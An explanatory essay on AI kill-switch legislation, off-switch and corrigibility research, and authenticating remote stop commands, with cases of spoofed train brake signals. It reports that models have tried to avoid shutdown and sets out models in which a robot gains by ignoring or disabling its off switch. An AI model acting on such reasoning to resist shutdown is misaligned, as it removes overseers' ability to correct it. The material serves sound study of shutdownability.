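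The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices. Their operators would have to comply if they sell access and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions annually, taking into account how companies make model weights available.

Within 90 days of enactment, the department would have to require these companies to maintain the ability to do four things:

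- stop inference, meaning the running of the model to produce answers
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. These would allow a fail-degraded response where a full stop would do too much harm. The department would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

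A "covered incident" is an event that gives the government power to intervene. Unintended conduct by a system counts if it kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Interference with a lawful shutdown instruction also counts, as does a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from whatever monitors it. The broadest trigger is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. This definition has no minimum level of harm, so it could cover both an agent that copies its own weights and one that persistently misunderstands its task.

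The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide whether to issue an order, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The incident must already have occurred, but a loss of control counts even if it has caused no harm. The action must be proportionate. The company would have to preserve the weights and its records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would verify this, for example by inspection, and the Secretary would report to Congress.

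A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violations connected with an emergency order. A company that earned $500 million a year from its model could owe a full year of that revenue after defying an emergency order for 25 days.

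The bill does not specify how a company should check that an order is genuine. An attacker who forged a convincing order could shut a model down worldwide, and the fines give companies a reason to obey quickly. The confirmation sent to the Secretary would probably expose the forgery, but only after the model had gone offline. The department could specify a method for checking orders in its rules or in the voluntary shutdown standards it would have to publish within 180 days.

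### The dispute over AI shutdown laws

The Hugging Face break-in gave the bill's supporters their main example. In *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act* (MacKenzie), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation endorses the bill as a common-sense safeguard for human control. The June cut-off provides another argument, since the government has already shown that it can shut a model down without a law written for the purpose. Anthropic objected to that order but said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute. H.R. 9917 would provide for consultation and appeals, but it would not stop a future administration from using export controls again.

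The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the incident began in an internal test of an unreleased model, while the bill covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI's critics could argue that the testing exclusion does not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming, its main example of such testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and the models had left theirs. Even then, the model might still fall outside the bill because nobody could buy access to it.

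Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that proposals for AI kill switches leave it unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. H.R. 9917 names the official in charge, but it is less clear what that official may shut off and when, because this depends largely on how "proportionate" and "loss-of-control" are interpreted.

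The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues, against the bill's supporters, that the switch would itself cause a disaster. The risk grows as hospitals, banks and utilities rely more on the same few models, because one order could then interrupt all of them. Backup systems would reduce the damage, but under the bill the department only has to consider requiring them.

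The White House prefers voluntary measures. An article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office describes an executive order of 2 June that asked companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before wider release, to test the models' hacking abilities. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that President Trump had encouraged "self-policing" and resisted anything that might hold the industry back. Voluntary testing may find a dangerous ability before release, but it does not require anyone to maintain an off switch afterwards.

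In late November, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, newly elected chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted a vote on it before the current Congress ends on 3 January. AP found no consensus on which ideas would make it into a final law.

One rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would give the emergency power to the Secretary of Commerce. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the Secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". Unlike H.R. 9917, the bill would therefore clearly cover models that a company is still testing, and the Secretary could act before any harm occurred. As introduced, it would also have stopped states from adding certain obligations of their own, but one of its sponsors has since proposed letting stricter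 state laws stand.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has his own AI kill switch bill. As of September, it had no timetable for a vote, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI. One of its criteria for superintelligence is the ability to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down.

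On 18 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch, which Feldgoise and colleagues list among the recent proposals. In Britain, an MP has proposed an amendment that would allow an AI to be shut down if it escapes human control. Mondaq's guide describes other countries' switches as at least as much of a worry, because the June order cut British users off without warning. Britain's own export powers could cover AI, but they would not restore access to an American model.

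### Whether the system has reason to allow it

All these laws would work better if AI systems did not resist being switched off, but models have already tried to avoid shutdown, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*. Even without a survival instinct, a system with almost any goal has a reason to stay on, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a system would have an incentive to leave its off switch alone. In the game, a robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but only the person knows for certain whether the action is good.

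Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The robot's choices then have these expected values:

act immediately: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

switch itself off: 0

let a faultless person decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

If the person makes no mistakes, the robot does best by letting them decide, because they will allow a good action and block a bad one. The robot has a reason to keep the switch working, since the person's decision gives it information it lacks.

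People make mistakes, however. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, the value of deferring becomes:

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

With a 10 per cent error rate, deferring is worth 5. At 40 per cent it is worth 2, the same as acting immediately, and above that the robot does better to ignore the person. A more confident robot tolerates fewer mistakes:

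| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a faultless person | Error rate at which the advantage disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

If the possible gain and loss are equal, a robot that thinks the action is probably good should defer only while the person is less likely than the robot to be wrong. The game also has no penalty for waiting. If the first robot lost 4 points by asking for a decision, it would gain nothing by deferring, even to a person who never made mistakes. In practice, waiting can do harm, as it did when Waymo's cars stopped in San Francisco's junctions to wait for remote assistants.

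The result depends on the robot sharing the person's interests. Moriarty doesn't share the crew's, so learning that they want to end his program gives him no reason to let them.

Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objected that even a robot designed to serve people may be given the wrong beliefs about what they want. Suppose a programming error makes the robot 99 per cent sure that an action is good, when the real chance is 60 per cent. A person who errs 5 per cent of the time tries to switch it off. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 9.4, so it ignores the person. In reality, acting is worth 2 and deferring 5.5. The off switch is meant to correct the designers' mistakes, but here a mistake removes the robot's reason to obey it. Carey argued that shutdown should depend on one small, verified module working correctly, not on all of the robot's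 beliefs and goals.

Another approach, called utility indifference, is to make the system indifferent to whether its off switch is pressed. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) examines this method. If a robot expects 10 points from carrying on and 1 from shutting down, its designers add 9 points whenever someone presses the switch. The robot then expects 10 points either way and gains nothing by preventing or causing a press.

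A robot that is indifferent to being shut down has no reason to protect its off switch. If the switch's cable were in its way and cutting the cable saved work worth 0.1 points, the robot would cut it. It might also build a second robot with no off switch. Soares and colleagues wanted a system that shuts down on command, does not manipulate the switch, and passes the same behaviour on to any system it creates. None of the methods they examined met all their requirements.

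Systems that learn by trial and error can also learn to avoid interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that can sort boxes indoors or earn a larger reward by carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, a person often stops the robot outdoors and brings it in. The robot may learn that going outside brings little reward and stay indoors, even though its owner would prefer it to fetch the boxes.

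Some learning methods avoid this bias. Q-learning judges an action by the best the robot could do next, not by what it actually did next, so an interruption need not lower the value it assigns to going outside. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, and showed how to modify another common method, Sarsa, to have the same property. Their proof covers what a robot learns in the long run, if it keeps exploring and the interruptions leave it enough chances to do so. It does not cover a system that understands what the button does and plans around it before anyone presses it.

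Later work has questioned the assumption that the person knows best. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let the robot and the person each know things that the other doesn't. For example, a person might see a warning light and want to shut down a robot that knows the light is faulty but cannot explain this. Even if both want the same outcome and the person reasons perfectly, the best strategy may be for the robot to avoid the shutdown. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the robot defer less often than if they could not communicate. These findings matter for AI agents that can read far more of a company's records than their supervisors can.

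In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024), Thornley, Roman and colleagues proposed training a system to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. It should prefer collecting ten coins to five in a one-hour run, but it should not prefer ten coins in a two-hour run to five in a one-hour run. Such a system would have little reason to give up coins to delay a shutdown, yet would still work well for as long as it ran. In their experiments, simple agents in small simulated grids learned roughly this behaviour. A language model is much harder to test because its preferences have to be inferred from its behaviour, which may be different in situations the testers did not try. An operator who cannot verify a model's preferences can still put the switch where the model has no access, such as on a power supply that no computer controls.

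## How a machine checks who is giving a command

A stop command sent by radio works from much farther away than a switch on the wall, which makes it useful in an emergency but also gives strangers a chance to send one. The receiver has to distinguish its owner's messages from everyone else's, and some receivers in daily use cannot.

### The brake link on American freight trains

The last car of an American freight train carries a radio device that replaced the caboose, where part of the crew used to ride. SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* explains that the device reports the condition of the rear to a second device in the locomotive and can apply the rear brakes on command. Air brakes respond to a drop in pressure that starts at the locomotive and travels back along a pipe, but sometimes the drop doesn't reach the rear. According to the NTSB, the US accident investigation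 agency, the locomotive's device normally radios the rear one in an emergency so that braking starts at both ends.

*End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)*, an advisory that the US cybersecurity agency CISA first published on 10 July 2025, describes a weakness (CVE-2025-1727) in the link between the front and rear of a train. Each message carries a checksum, a few digits that the sender calculates from the rest of the message. If interference changes part of the message, the checksum no longer matches and the receiver can discard the message. But the calculation involves no secret, so a stranger can also send a message with a correct checksum. CISA warns that an attacker could stop a train suddenly or cause its brakes to fail.

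Neil Smith, one of two researchers CISA credits, found the flaw in 2012 and reported it to the US government. By Smith's account in SecurityWeek, the Association of American Railroads (AAR), which maintains the protocol, wanted the flaw proven in the real world, not just in a laboratory. That would have meant interfering with a real train's brakes. The other researcher, Eric Reuter, presented the flaw at a hacker conference in 2018. Smith later learned that someone had reported it to the AAR as early as 2005.

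The railways gave their fullest public answer in 2016, after a magazine article based on Smith's claims. In *Railroad Association Denies Smart Train Cyber Vulnerabilities* (Morris, 2016), the AAR's Tom Farmer called the article inaccurate and said that freight railways had never had a derailment caused by hacking. He also said that a national laboratory had been working with the industry for almost five years. Neither point shows that the brake link can recognise a false message. In a thread on X quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, Smith wrote that the AAR had more recently declined to act because the devices were at the "end of life", although trains still use them. The AAR did not respond to Cybersecurity Dive's request for comment.

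Smith and CISA disagree about how hard an attack would be. Smith says that equipment costing less than $500 could control a train's brakes from far away and could shut down the national network. CISA's Chris Butera told SecurityWeek that an attacker would need specialised equipment, deep knowledge of the protocol and access to the railway lines, which makes a widespread attack less feasible. CISA had received no reports of anyone exploiting the flaw when it last updated the advisory, in September 2025. Both can be right about a single train, since Butera's argument is mainly about how many people an attacker would need to stop trains across a continent.

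The AAR chose a new radio standard in spring 2025. Ondas (2025), a company that helped develop the standard and hopes to sell the equipment, estimated that more than 25,000 locomotives and about 45,000 rear devices would need upgrades, and expected the upgrades to begin in 2026. Smith expected no new systems before 2027. FDD's *U.S. Rail Systems at Risk After Industry Ignored Decades-Old Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank, reports Smith's estimate that full replacement could take more than five years and cost over $7 billion. Siemens, which makes some of the existing devices, plans no software fix for them because the weakness lies in the shared protocol. If a railway replaced only its rear devices, the new ones could not decode signals from its locomotives.

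### Poland's false radio stops

Polish trains have a similar weakness, and people have exploited it many times. Railway staff can send a "radio-stop" signal that makes nearby trains brake, and the older analogue equipment does not check who sent it. In late August 2023, false signals stopped more than 20 trains near Szczecin, according to CFTS, a Ukrainian transport site. Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) reported that nearly 100 trains were stopped or delayed that weekend. TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms* reported that more false signals stopped 25 passenger trains on 29 August, with an average delay of seven minutes. Prosecutors charged two men, one of them a police officer, over unauthorised signals.

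According to Radio Kraków, the head of the rail operator PKP PLK told the Polish news agency PAP in a written statement that false stops were fairly common and never affected safety, and that the radio-stop system had prevented many dangerous events. But Poland's internal security agency later announced the arrest of a 57-year-old man in Wrocław who, it said, had risked a major disaster by stopping trains on the city's bridges for more than a year (ABW, 2025). The operator's figures on delays are good evidence that most false stops are only a nuisance, but they can't show that it is safe to stop everywhere on the network.

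Switching the system off would have removed a protection, so Poland is replacing it gradually. Ministerstwo Infrastruktury (2025), the infrastructure ministry, told parliament that the analogue system could be switched off only once digital radio was running, and that it could not give an end date. The main project covers about 13,800 kilometres of line. According to PKP PLK's *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026), the operator had digital radio in service, or about to enter service, on about 1,500 kilometres by early 2026, and the new system greatly reduces the risk of false alarms. In the meantime, the operator has been replacing 500 old radio sets with models that can use a modified stop signal that is harder to imitate.

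### A tag that only the right sender can compute

What both railways' older radios lack is message authentication. Suppose a control room wants to stop a driverless bus and sends it this message:

stop, bus 17, counter 4182

The control room and the bus share a secret key, a random string of 128 ones and zeros. The control room's computer feeds the message and the key into a standard function, such as HMAC, and sends the first 64 digits of the result with the message as its tag. The bus repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and brakes only if it gets the same tag. Changing "17" to "18" changes the tag unpredictably, so an attacker cannot work out the tag for an altered or new message.

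The attacker can still guess. There are 2⁶⁴ possible tags, so the chance that one guess is right is:

1 ÷ 18,446,744,073,709,551,616 = 5.4 × 10⁻²⁰

An attacker making 1,000 guesses a second would need about 585 million years to try every 64-bit tag, but could try all 65,536 possible 16-bit tags in just over a minute.

The key has to be longer than the tag because an attacker can test keys in private. Someone who has recorded one message and its tag can try keys on their own computer until one produces that tag, and the bus cannot limit those attempts. If the key had only 32 binary digits, a fast computer could try all 4.3 billion keys in minutes or less. With 128 digits, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys, far too many to search.

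The tag does not hide the message, but a stop command doesn't need to be secret. Encryption would hide the message but might not protect it from changes. In some ciphers, including the digit-by-digit one that Frankel described for missile codes, changing a digit of the encrypted text changes the same digit of the decoded message. An attacker who knows where the bus number appears in the message could redirect an order without reading it.

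### Old messages sent again

An attacker who records a genuine stop command can send it again the next day without knowing the key. The tag is still correct, because the message hasn't changed. This is called a replay, and the counter prevents it. Once the bus has accepted message 4182, it refuses 4182 and anything lower. It accepts 4185 even if 4183 and 4184 never arrived, since radio messages sometimes get lost.

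iTnews' *Hackers can slam on Bluetooth-connected trailer brakes, researchers find* reported in November 2026 that Elecbrakes' electric trailer brake controllers, sold in Australia and New Zealand, accepted brake commands from any Bluetooth device within 10 to 100 metres. One of the researchers became curious when the remote in their car connected to somebody else's trailer. The commands had no sequence numbers, so someone could also record and replay them. Full braking at the wrong moment could make a trailer jackknife, though Elecbrakes knew of no damage or injury.

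With the company's fix, a phone becomes a trusted sender only if the person pairing it with the controller has access to the car's brake pedal, which a stranger in the next lane does not have. About four months after releasing the new software, Elecbrakes said that 60 to 70 per cent of the controllers connecting each day had it. Owners have to start the update themselves. The company was still working on a remedy for an older model.

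The bus must store the last counter number through a power cut, or it will accept every old message after restarting. If the control room restores its computer from last week's backup, the computer's counter may be too low, and the bus will reject a genuine stop command.

Counters also don't protect against delayed messages. If an attacker jams the bus's receiver while recording message 4182, then sends the recording an hour later, the bus will obey because it hasn't seen that number before. A delayed stop command would stop the bus needlessly, but a delayed start command could kill someone who has since walked in front of it. For start commands, the bus can first send the control room a new random number and accept only a reply whose tag covers that number. Petrie's chips use the same precaution against old licences. This check requires an extra exchange of messages, which is a reason to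 avoid it for an urgent stop.

### Lost and stolen keys

If the control room loses its key, its stop commands no longer work. The company can keep a backup key in another building, but the bus still needs a red stop button that works without a key.

A stolen key is worse, because the bus cannot distinguish the thief from the control room. The company has to cancel the key on every vehicle that uses it and install a new one. It shouldn't encrypt the new key with the old one, since the thief could then read it. It can instead encrypt the new key with a second key, which it stores on each bus and otherwise keeps offline, or send a technician to the depot to install the new key by cable. If each bus has a different key, a thief who takes one bus apart to get its key can command only that bus.

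Digital signatures reduce the problem further. The control room signs each command with a private key, and each bus checks the signature with a matching public key that cannot create signatures. An attacker who takes a bus apart therefore finds nothing that could be used to give orders. But the control room's private key becomes more valuable, because it may work on the whole fleet. Signatures are also longer, which matters on a slow radio link. A common type takes 64 bytes, compared with 8 for the tag in the example.

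### When the mathematics weakens

All of this depends on nobody finding a shortcut through the mathematics. In 2004 the cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues found one for MD5, a function that many digital signatures relied on, and produced two different messages with the same MD5 result. Some systems kept using MD5 for years, and in 2012 researchers discovered that a spying program called Flame had exploited the weakness to pass as a genuine Microsoft update.

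A bus may run for 15 years and a locomotive for 40, so the designer of such a long-lived machine has to assume that its signature algorithms will need replacing. Each message can carry a number that identifies the algorithm, and the receiver needs spare memory and processing power for a larger one. For example, signatures in ML-DSA, a newer US standard designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers, take at least 2,420 bytes, nearly 40 times as much as the 64-byte type.

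Replaceable algorithms create two further problems. First, an attacker may ask the machine to use the old, broken algorithm, so the machine must be able to disable it permanently, for example by blowing a fuse like those phones use to reject old software. Second, the replacement arrives as a software update that the machine must authenticate. If the machine checks updates with the broken algorithm, an attacker can install their own update before the replacement arrives. Requiring two signatures on every update, made with unrelated algorithms, keeps updates protected if one algorithm is broken. American railways would have found it easier to replace the brake link if its designers had planned for a successor.

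### Buses their maker could stop

Authentication can work correctly and still let the wrong party control a machine. In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in the Oslo area, examined the connections of two electric buses, one Dutch and one made by the Chinese company Yutong, in a disused mine where outside radio signals could not interfere. Ruter found that Yutong could reach its bus over the mobile network to update software and diagnose faults, and that this link extended to the control system for the battery and power supply. In theory, Yutong could have used this access to stop the bus or make it unusable. Ruter did not find that anyone could steer the bus remotely, and the bus's cameras had no internet connection.

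Yutong replied that it follows the laws of the places where its vehicles run. It said it uses vehicle data only for maintenance and improvement, stores it encrypted in Frankfurt, and lets nobody view it without the customer's authorisation. This reply is more about privacy than about Ruter's question, which was what an update could do to the bus. In January 2026, British press reports said that a government inquiry into Yutong buses had also found that it was technically possible to stop them remotely.

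Neither finding means that Yutong built an off switch or intended to use one. Any manufacturer that can replace the software in a vehicle's drive system can probably stop the vehicle, wherever the manufacturer is based. A valid signature would prove that an update came from Yutong, but Ruter questioned whether Yutong should be able to install it on its own. The operator could also require its own signature and hold each update until its engineers have tested it on one bus. That would delay urgent repairs, including security fixes.

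### Two people for the gravest commands

Nuclear weapons have some of the strictest command locks. A permissive action link prevents a weapon from being armed without the correct code, and later versions also disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. The crew with the weapon normally has to receive the code from higher command, so having the weapon is not enough to use it.

How well a code protects a system depends on the people who manage it. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had kept the unlocking codes of its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros for years so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied ever using such a code. If Blair was right, the officers bypassed the lock much as German metalworkers bypassed their machine guards.

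The two-person rule requires two authorised people to act together. In a Minuteman launch centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. If one officer in 1,000 would misuse a key, and pairs formed at random, about one pair in a million would consist of two such officers. This figure assumes that the officers decide independently, but a forged order that convinces one will probably convince the other, just as a power dip can trip both channels of a boiler's shutoff.

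The rule also makes genuine commands less reliable. If each person is independently absent, ill or unconvinced 2 per cent of the time, the pair will fail to act about 4 per cent of the time (1 − 0.98²). That rate may be acceptable for launching a missile or restarting a reactor, but it is poor for an emergency stop. Designers can keep the rule's protection and still have a reliable stop by requiring both people to start the system but letting either one stop it.

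### Splitting a key into pieces

Secret sharing applies the two-person idea to the key itself, as in Frankel's split codes. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. Suppose a company wants any two of three managers to be able to recover a secret number, 7. The arithmetic takes place on a clock with 11 hours, numbered 0 to 10, so that 11 becomes 0 and 12 becomes 1. The company picks a random step, say 5, and gives each manager a piece by counting forward from the secret:

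piece 1: 7 + 5 = 12, which is 1 on the clock

piece 2: 7 + 2 × 5 = 17, which is 6

piece 3: 7 + 3 × 5 = 22, which is 0

The managers who hold pieces 1 and 2 can see that the number rises by 5 from one piece to the next. Going back one step from piece 1 gives 1 − 5 = −4, which is 7 on the clock. The other pairs can do the same.

One manager alone learns nothing about the secret. The holder of piece 2 knows only that two equal steps from the secret lead to 6. The secret could be 4 with a step of 1, or 3 with a step of 7, since 3 + 14 = 17, which is 6 on the 11-hour clock. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one step size, so all remain equally likely. A real system uses a clock with more hours than there are possible keys, and it replaces the equal steps with a curve if it requires three or more people.

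A company can split the key that signs commands into three pieces, each held by a different manager, so that any two pieces can rebuild it. The company can then lose one piece without losing the key, and a thief has to steal two. But when the managers combine their pieces, the whole key is on one computer, where malware could copy it. In newer methods, each manager's own device produces part of the signature, so the key never exists in one place. With either method, a valid signature doesn't show whether the managers understood what they were approving.

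### Spoken passwords and familiar voices

Everyone in earshot of a spoken password learns it. Like the checksum on the brake link, it proves only that whoever sends the command knows something others may also know. It has no counter, so a recording works as well as the original. Picard's spoken command codes had the same fault.

Recognising the speaker's voice used to add some protection, but software can now imitate a voice from a short recording. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid played people short clips of real and cloned voices. The listeners took a clone for the person it imitated about 80 per cent of the time. They correctly identified a voice as artificial only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The listeners did not know the speakers, so a close colleague might do better, or might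 do worse if the order is urgent and the line is bad.

Automatic checks have also failed. In 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox used a clone of his own voice to get past the telephone voice check at his British bank. He also had to give his date of birth, which other people can often find out. This was one account at one bank, and both voice checks and cloning software have changed since. Asking the caller to repeat a random phrase stops someone who is playing a recording, but not someone using software that can speak any phrase in the cloned voice.

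Staff who receive a serious order by phone can hang up and call back on a number they already have. A better arrangement is to treat the spoken order as a request that the caller must confirm on a device that holds a key. Spoken commands are still useful for stopping a machine. It makes sense for a factory robot to stop when a visitor shouts "stop", without checking who the visitor is.

### Making sure the machine is real

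People also need to authenticate machines. On a shared computer, a student could leave a program running that displays a perfect copy of the login screen. When the next user types a name and password, the program saves them, shows an error message and then lets the real login screen appear. The user assumes they mistyped. A stronger password would not help, because the user would still type it into the fake screen.

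A trusted path is a channel between the user and the operating system that ordinary programs can neither imitate nor intercept. The user can open it with a secure attention key, a key or combination that the operating system always handles itself, such as Ctrl+Alt+Delete in Windows. Pressing it brings up the real system's screen, even if a program is displaying a fake login screen. The US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for secure computers, known as the Orange Book, required a trusted path in systems rated B2 or higher.

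Pressing a special key combination before entering a password protects against fake login screens only if users remember to do it, and a user in a hurry may not if the fake screen already shows a password box. The trusted path, meaning the protected connection between the user and the system, also has to include the display. A manager who approves a command with a secure card still relies on the screen to show which command it is, and malware could display "stop bus 17" while sending the card "release all buses" to sign. Some banks give customers a small device with its own screen, which shows the amount and the recipient before the customer confirms a payment. A control room could use the same kind of device for commands.

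On a ship, a trusted path might be a panel wired directly to the real controls, in a place that no simulation can reproduce. Picard had no such panel in the simulated *Enterprise*, and he could not have trusted one if he had found it there.

### How much proof each command needs

These methods take time and sometimes fail, so a machine should not require all of them for every command. It is sensible to require little proof for a local stop, more for a remote stop, and the most for a restart or a transfer of control. Someone who presses a button on a bus can stop only that bus and is likely to be seen, while someone with a radio can stop many vehicles from out of sight.

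This example uses invented figures to show how the rule fares against false stops. Each year, a bus company has 10 real emergencies that need the remote stop and 10 that need the button on board. Failing to stop the bus in time costs £1 million on average. Pranksters attempt 100 false remote stops and 5 false local ones, each costing £2,000. An automatic tag fails in one emergency in 1,000. A code that staff must look up and type makes the stop too late in one emergency in ten. A badge reader on the local button keeps it from working in one emergency in ten, because the person who sees the danger is a passenger without a badge.

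| Stop control | Proof required | Cost of false stops a year | Cost of missed stops a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote | None | £200,000 | £0 |
| Remote | Automatic tag | Almost nothing | £10,000 |
| Remote | Typed code | Almost nothing | £1,000,000 |
| Local | None | £10,000 | £0 |
| Local | Staff badge | Almost nothing | £1,000,000 |

A remote stop command should require proof of who sent it, but a device should supply that proof so the sender loses no time. Poland's move to digital radio should achieve roughly this. It is better to let anyone use the local stop button, because misuse is rare and refusing a stop can do serious harm. If false stops were far more harmful, as they would be on a fast road, the local button might need a cover or a short delay, but requiring a badge would still prevent passengers from using it.

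The company can check a restart command strictly because a delay usually only wastes time. It can demand a fresh random number, a signature and confirmation from someone who has looked under the bus. Transferring control should have checks at least as strict, since whoever receives it can then give every other order. Two people should approve a transfer through a trusted path, and the current operator should see a clear notice of it. Stopping the whole fleet at once also needs some of the strictest checks, because one false command could strand thousands of people, some of them in dangerous places.

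The rule depends on a stop being reversible and leading to a safe state. Destroying a missile in flight is irreversible, and switching off an aircraft's engines may be too. Those commands need as much proof of who sent them as a launch or a transfer of control, even if some genuine stops then come too late.

Better proof of who sent a command also does not prevent false stops caused by lost contact. An attacker with no key can jam the radio, and a machine that stops when it loses contact will stop. In *Weekly Wrap*, Sear describes a case with no attacker, in which a fault in the digital radio between drivers and signallers disrupted trains across southern England. Sear writes that when that link is in doubt, the responsible course is to limit or stop services until engineers are confident that emergency calls will get through.

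## How privilege separation limits what a program can command

Privilege separation splits a system into parts that each hold only the powers their own work needs, which limits the damage a fault can do. A program normally runs with all the rights of the person who started it, so a fault in a photo viewer can delete that person's tax records. Commands need similar limits, because a system that knows who sent a command must still decide whether to obey it. For example, a bus company's control room may have good reason to stop a bus but none to rewrite its braking software, even if the same key could sign both orders.

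### Rules for granting permission

Many of the rules engineers still follow come from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). The best known is least privilege, which means giving every program and user only the rights the job requires. In their airline example, a reservation agent can make and cancel bookings, while a boarding agent can also print the passenger list. The airline may withhold printing from reservation agents so that a police request for the list has to go to a manager.

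They used "fail-safe defaults" to mean that a system should refuse any access that no rule expressly permits. The designer of a large system is likely to forget some rules. Someone who needs a forgotten permission will soon complain, but a forgotten prohibition leaves access open and may go unnoticed for years. Such a permission check works like a fail-secure lock, not like a machine's fail-safe stop, and it may also refuse a stop command.

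Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted the system to check every access, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Reusing an earlier result is faster, but if an employee loses a right at noon, a system that relies on the morning's check will keep accepting their commands.

"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (1975) recommended, where practical, a lock with two keys held by different people or programs, like the arrangement in a Minuteman launch centre. The paper called this "separation of privilege", which is easy to confuse with privilege separation.

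### What keeps the parts separate

Permission rules can't restrain a program that can rewrite them, so the processor has to enforce the most basic ones. It stores one bit that records whether the running code is privileged. In the simple design that Saltzer and Schroeder describe, two more numbers define the program's share of memory, such as 1,000 locations starting at 40,000. The processor checks every address the program uses against these limits, and would block an attempt to write to location 41,200. Only privileged code can change the limits, which on most computers means the kernel, the core of the operating system. Modern processors have more privilege levels and more detailed maps of memory, but they work on the same principle.

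Ordinary programs still need to write files and send messages, which they do through system calls. A system call is an instruction that switches the processor to privileged mode and jumps to a fixed entry point in the kernel, so the program can't choose which privileged code to run. The program passes a number identifying the service and a few details, such as a file name, and the kernel checks whether the program is allowed to use that service. A system call might take a tenth of a microsecond, roughly a hundred times as long as calling a function inside the program, but few programs make enough system calls for this to matter.

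The kernel also separates programs from one another by running each as a process with its own memory. Processes can exchange messages and can share a piece of memory if both have arranged it. The kernel checks whether a process may use a particular channel but doesn't interpret the messages, so the receiving program has to check their contents.

All the processes on a computer depend on the same kernel, and a flaw in it can expose them all. A virtual machine reduces this dependence by running a complete operating system, with its own kernel, on a simulated computer. That operating system sends requests to simulated disks and network cards, and a program called a hypervisor checks each request before carrying it out on the real hardware. Virtual machines use more memory than extra processes would, because each one runs its own operating system.

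Separate hardware gives the strongest isolation. If a bus has one computer for its passenger screens and another for its brakes, the screen computer can affect the brakes only by sending signals over the cable between them, and the braking computer checks those signals. The designer can also make the link one-way by using an optical fibre with a light source at the braking computer's end and a sensor at the other. Speed readings can then reach the screens, but nothing can travel back. A second computer costs money, takes up space and needs maintenance, so designers tend to reserve it for functions where a fault could kill someone.

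### OpenSSH

OpenSSH lets people log in to a computer over a network. It has to read data from anyone who connects before it knows who they are. It also needs superuser rights, which allow complete control of the machine, to check passwords and start sessions for different users. In early versions, one process did both jobs, so an error in the code that read network data could let an attacker take control of the machine.

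In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) split the program so that a small privileged process, called the monitor, starts an unprivileged process for each connection to handle all the network data. Until the user has logged in, the unprivileged process runs under an identity with no special rights and can see only an empty directory in the file system. When it needs a privileged operation, it sends the monitor a request from a fixed list. The monitor tracks how far the login has progressed and accepts only the requests that belong to that stage.

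| Stage | Requests the monitor accepts |
|---|---|
| Setting up encryption | Supply the numbers for a key exchange, and sign the exchange with the server's private key, once each |
| Identifying the user | Check whether a user name is valid, once |
| Proving identity | Check a password, a public key or another proof |
| Logged in | Renew the encryption keys, and open or close a terminal |

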